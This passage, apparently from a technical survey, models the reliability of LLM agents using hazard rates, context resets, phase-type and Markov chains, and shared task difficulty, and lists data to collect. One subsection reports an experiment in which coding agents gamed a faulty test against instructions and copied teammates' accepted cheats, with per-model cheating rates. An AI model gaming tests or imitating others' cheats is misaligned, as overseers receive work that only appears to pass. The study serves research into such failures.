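An agent's hazard may depend on the length of its context. If the hazard rises by 0.00048 with each step since the context was last empty, the lifetime is roughly Weibull with k = 2, and about 55% of runs survive 50 steps. If the software clears the context halfway through, the cumulative hazard halves and survival rises to 74%. With a reset every ten steps, survival is 89%. These figures ignore the effect of losing any useful information at a reset.

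If each reset makes the agent as good as new, the model is semi-Markov, with a clock that restarts at every reset. The probability of surviving m equal stretches of n steps is then S(n)^m.

A reset helps less if errors persist in files, notes or the plan. In the two-phase example, a reset at step 25 that always returns the agent to the clean state raises the probability of surviving to step 50 from 55% to 65%. If the reset works for only 37% of error-laden agents, the probability is 58%. If it works for none, the probability stays at 55%.

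The 37% comes from a similar repair. Wang and colleagues estimate that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. These estimates are uncertain because a language model made them by reading the logs, and nobody reran the agents.

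When both context length and file errors matter, the model must track them separately. A new file error does not shorten the context, so it must not restart the context clock. A Markov regenerative process can track both by treating context resets as regeneration points and new file errors as ordinary jumps between them. Each reset returns the clock to zero, but the state still records whether the files contain errors.

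### Counting steps instead of time

An agent acts in whole steps, so a discrete-time model is more natural than a continuous one. If it fails with probability p at every step, its lifetime is geometric:

S(n) = (1 − p)^n.

This is the discrete counterpart of the exponential and is also memoryless. With several phases, the lifetime is discrete phase-type. If a is the row vector of starting probabilities and T is the matrix of one-step probabilities of moving between phases without failing,

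S(n) = a T^n **1**,

where **1** is a column of ones. If the rates in the two-phase example are instead probabilities per step, the rows of T are (0.949, 0.05) and (0, 0.98), and survival to step 50 is 54.3%, compared with 54.5% in continuous time.

Using a per-step failure probability p as an exponential rate is less accurate when p is large. If p is 0.3, the exponential gives a 74% chance of surviving one step, not 70%. Setting the rate to −ln(1 − p) corrects this for a single state. Some discrete-time chains have no exact continuous-time version, such as the chain for an agent that always alternates between editing and testing.

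Two agents can also fail at the same step, so a priority-AND gate needs a rule for ties. If both fail with probability p per step, independently, the first failure is a tie with probability p/(2 − p), which is 0.05% for p = 0.001 and 18% for p = 0.3. In a continuous-time model, independent components never fail at the same moment.

Discrete time makes fixed limits easier to represent. A reset after exactly 50 steps needs only a counter with 50 values, whereas continuous phases could only approximate it. More generally, *Reliability inference for semi-Markov models based on multiple trajectories* (Trevezas, Hamdaoui and Votsi, 2026) turns a discrete-time semi-Markov process into an ordinary Markov chain by adding the number of steps since the last jump to the state. It also shows that the full mean time to failure cannot be determined from observations up to a fixed horizon without assumptions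 about what happens later. If every logged run stops after 200 steps, the hazard at step 300 cannot be estimated from the data alone.

An analyst can convert steps into tokens by assigning each step a random number of tokens and summing them until failure. *Random Reward Phase-Type Distributions with Applications in Latent Severity Modeling* (2026) shows that for suitable distributions of these numbers, the total is also discrete phase-type.

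### Shared task difficulty

Extra states for each agent do not capture what several agents working on the same task have in common. Suppose an agent fails with probability 0.1 on easy tasks and 0.5 on hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Its overall failure probability is 0.3. If two agents attempt the same task, both fail with probability

(0.1² + 0.5²)/2 = 0.13,

not 0.3² = 0.09. With three agents, the probability that all fail is 0.063, more than twice the 0.027 that independence implies.

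The first agent's failure is evidence that the task is hard, so a spare agent that takes over fails with probability 0.13/0.3, or 43%, even if it starts with an empty context and clean files.

For an OR gate, assuming independence instead overestimates the probability of failure. At least one of the two agents fails with probability 0.47, compared with 0.51 under independence.

The fault tree can account for shared task difficulty if the analyst solves it once for each difficulty level and averages the results. Averaging each agent's failure probability over the difficulty levels before combining the probabilities in the gates gives the wrong answer. In a single Markov chain, the difficulty is part of the starting state, is shared by all the agents, and never changes.

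Repeated runs of the same task can be used to measure how much difficulty varies between tasks. Two runs both fail with probability 0.13, compared with 0.09 under independence, and the gap of 0.04 is the variance of the failure probability across tasks. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes the corresponding gap for successes as a check. Here two runs both succeed with probability 0.53, compared with 0.49 under independence, also a gap of 0.04. Any other condition the runs share, such as a common prompt template, would also produce a gap.

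### A rate that jumps when a teammate cheats

One agent's behaviour can also change another's failure rate. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems in which one test had a wrong expected answer, so correct programs failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to that test. An agent could cheat anyway, or follow the rule and report the faulty test. In the team experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether it had passed the tests and been accepted.

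The table gives the share of agents that cheated, by the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Most of the increase comes with the first accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

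If cheating counts as failure, each agent's failure rate jumps when a particular event happens elsewhere in the system, so the Markov chain must record whether that event has happened. Load sharing between pumps is a closer match than a functional dependency gate, whose trigger makes the dependent components fail outright.

The effect on redundancy can be large. Suppose two gpt-4.1 agents work one after the other, and the second can see the first one's code. The first cheats with probability 9%. If it does, the second cheats with probability 86%, so both cheat with probability 7.7%. If the second agent's rate stayed at 9%, they would both cheat with probability 0.8%.

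The gap was even wider in teams that built up their own records. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. Part of this gap may exist because cheating was harder or less tempting on the problems where no teammate had cheated. The experiment behind the table avoids this confound because Vaid controlled the number of accepted cheats.

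The jump is only partly reversible. Adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%.

Starting a fresh agent worked better than continuing the same conversation with an empty record. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a difference small enough to be due to chance with 168 agents per group. A new context was therefore close to a full restart for this kind of failure.

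### Published models of agents

*Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou et al., 2026) fits a hidden Markov model to real outcomes from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Each model answered long series of separate questions, one on reading and one on programming, with all earlier questions and answers still in the context. In the fitted model, the probability of a correct answer depends on a hidden state that can change from one question to the next.

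The chosen models had three hidden states for Claude's reading series and GPT-5.2's programming series, and one state, meaning no memory, for the other two. For Claude's reading series, the states had success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%, and the worst state lasted about 16 questions on average.

The evidence for these states is weak. On the last 30% of Claude's reading series, held back for testing, the three-state model gave the full set of observed outcomes a probability only about 24% higher than the one-state model did. Shuffling the outcomes, which should destroy any effect of memory, barely changed the estimated reliability or its uncertainty. The three-state model gave a wider range of uncertainty than a model without memory, but it also did so on simulated data with no memory. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues caution that the results are not direct evidence that accumulated context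 affects reliability in real use.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* describes TraceToChain, a program that fits a discrete Markov chain to agent logs:

1. Group similar steps, such as planning, tool calls and retries, into states.
2. Count the transitions between states and the exits to success or failure.
3. Test whether the previous state improves predictions once the current state is known.
4. Compare the predicted number of steps to success with the observed number.

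Both tests are necessary. On 15 simulated sets of logs in which the previous state did matter, the third step detected the problem every time and the fourth never did. In the main validation, predicted success rates at each step limit were within 5.3 percentage points of those in held-out logs. However, a Markov chain generated those logs, so the result shows that the program can recover a Markov chain but doesn't show that real agents behave like one.

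*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) recovers state machines from recorded agent runs and uses them to predict failures and next steps. On one benchmark, a single machine could reproduce the recorded behaviour of four different chat models. An analyst might therefore keep the same states when the chat model changes and re-estimate only the rates. However, reproducing the order of steps does not show that the failure rate depends only on the current state.

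Other work assumes a Markov chain and derives its consequences. *The 4/δ Bound* (2025) models a loop in which a language model revises its output until a verifier accepts it. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) classifies each state of written reasoning as correct or wrong and assumes a maximum error probability per step. In its example, with 12 steps and a maximum of 0.03, the reasoning stays correct through all 12 steps with probability at least 0.97^12, or about 69%. The paper treats whether the Markov model is adequate as an empirical question.

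None of these papers fits a phase-type or semi-Markov lifetime to the failure times of real agents. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* lists semi-Markov durations as future work.

### What to measure

To set the rates in a fault tree, an analyst would need the following data:

- **Errors and repairs by step.** Logs should show when each error entered, when the agent corrected it and when the run failed. Successful runs need the same labels, because they contribute steps at risk.
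- **Context length and resets.** For each reset, the log should record what the agent kept, including files, notes and the plan.
- **Failure rates after controlled histories.** Inserting errors into the history, as Sinha and colleagues did, could measure an agent's failure rate in each state without waiting for errors to arise.
- **Repeated runs and checkpoints.** These separate the effects of task difficulty and length from changes during a run.
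- **Information from other agents.** The log should record which teammates' work an agent had seen, and whether the system had accepted it.
- **The reason each run ended.** Zhao and colleagues excluded 1,197 of 5,040 planned runs because they ended abnormally or never finished, mostly for infrastructure reasons. In one set of 58 failed runs, Wang and colleagues found that a provider's content filter had crashed 26. Such crashes belong in a separate basic event, for which a constant rate per model call may be reasonable.

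Some rates take much more data to estimate than others. In the two-phase example without repairs, about 2 of every 100 agents fail directly from the clean state, and the rest slip into the error-laden state first. With 100 runs observed until failure, the standard error of the slip rate is about 10% of its value, but that of the clean-state failure rate is about 70%. Measuring the clean-state failure rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, would take about 4,900 runs. That rate matters most for tasks of one or two steps, because the agent has had little time to slip.
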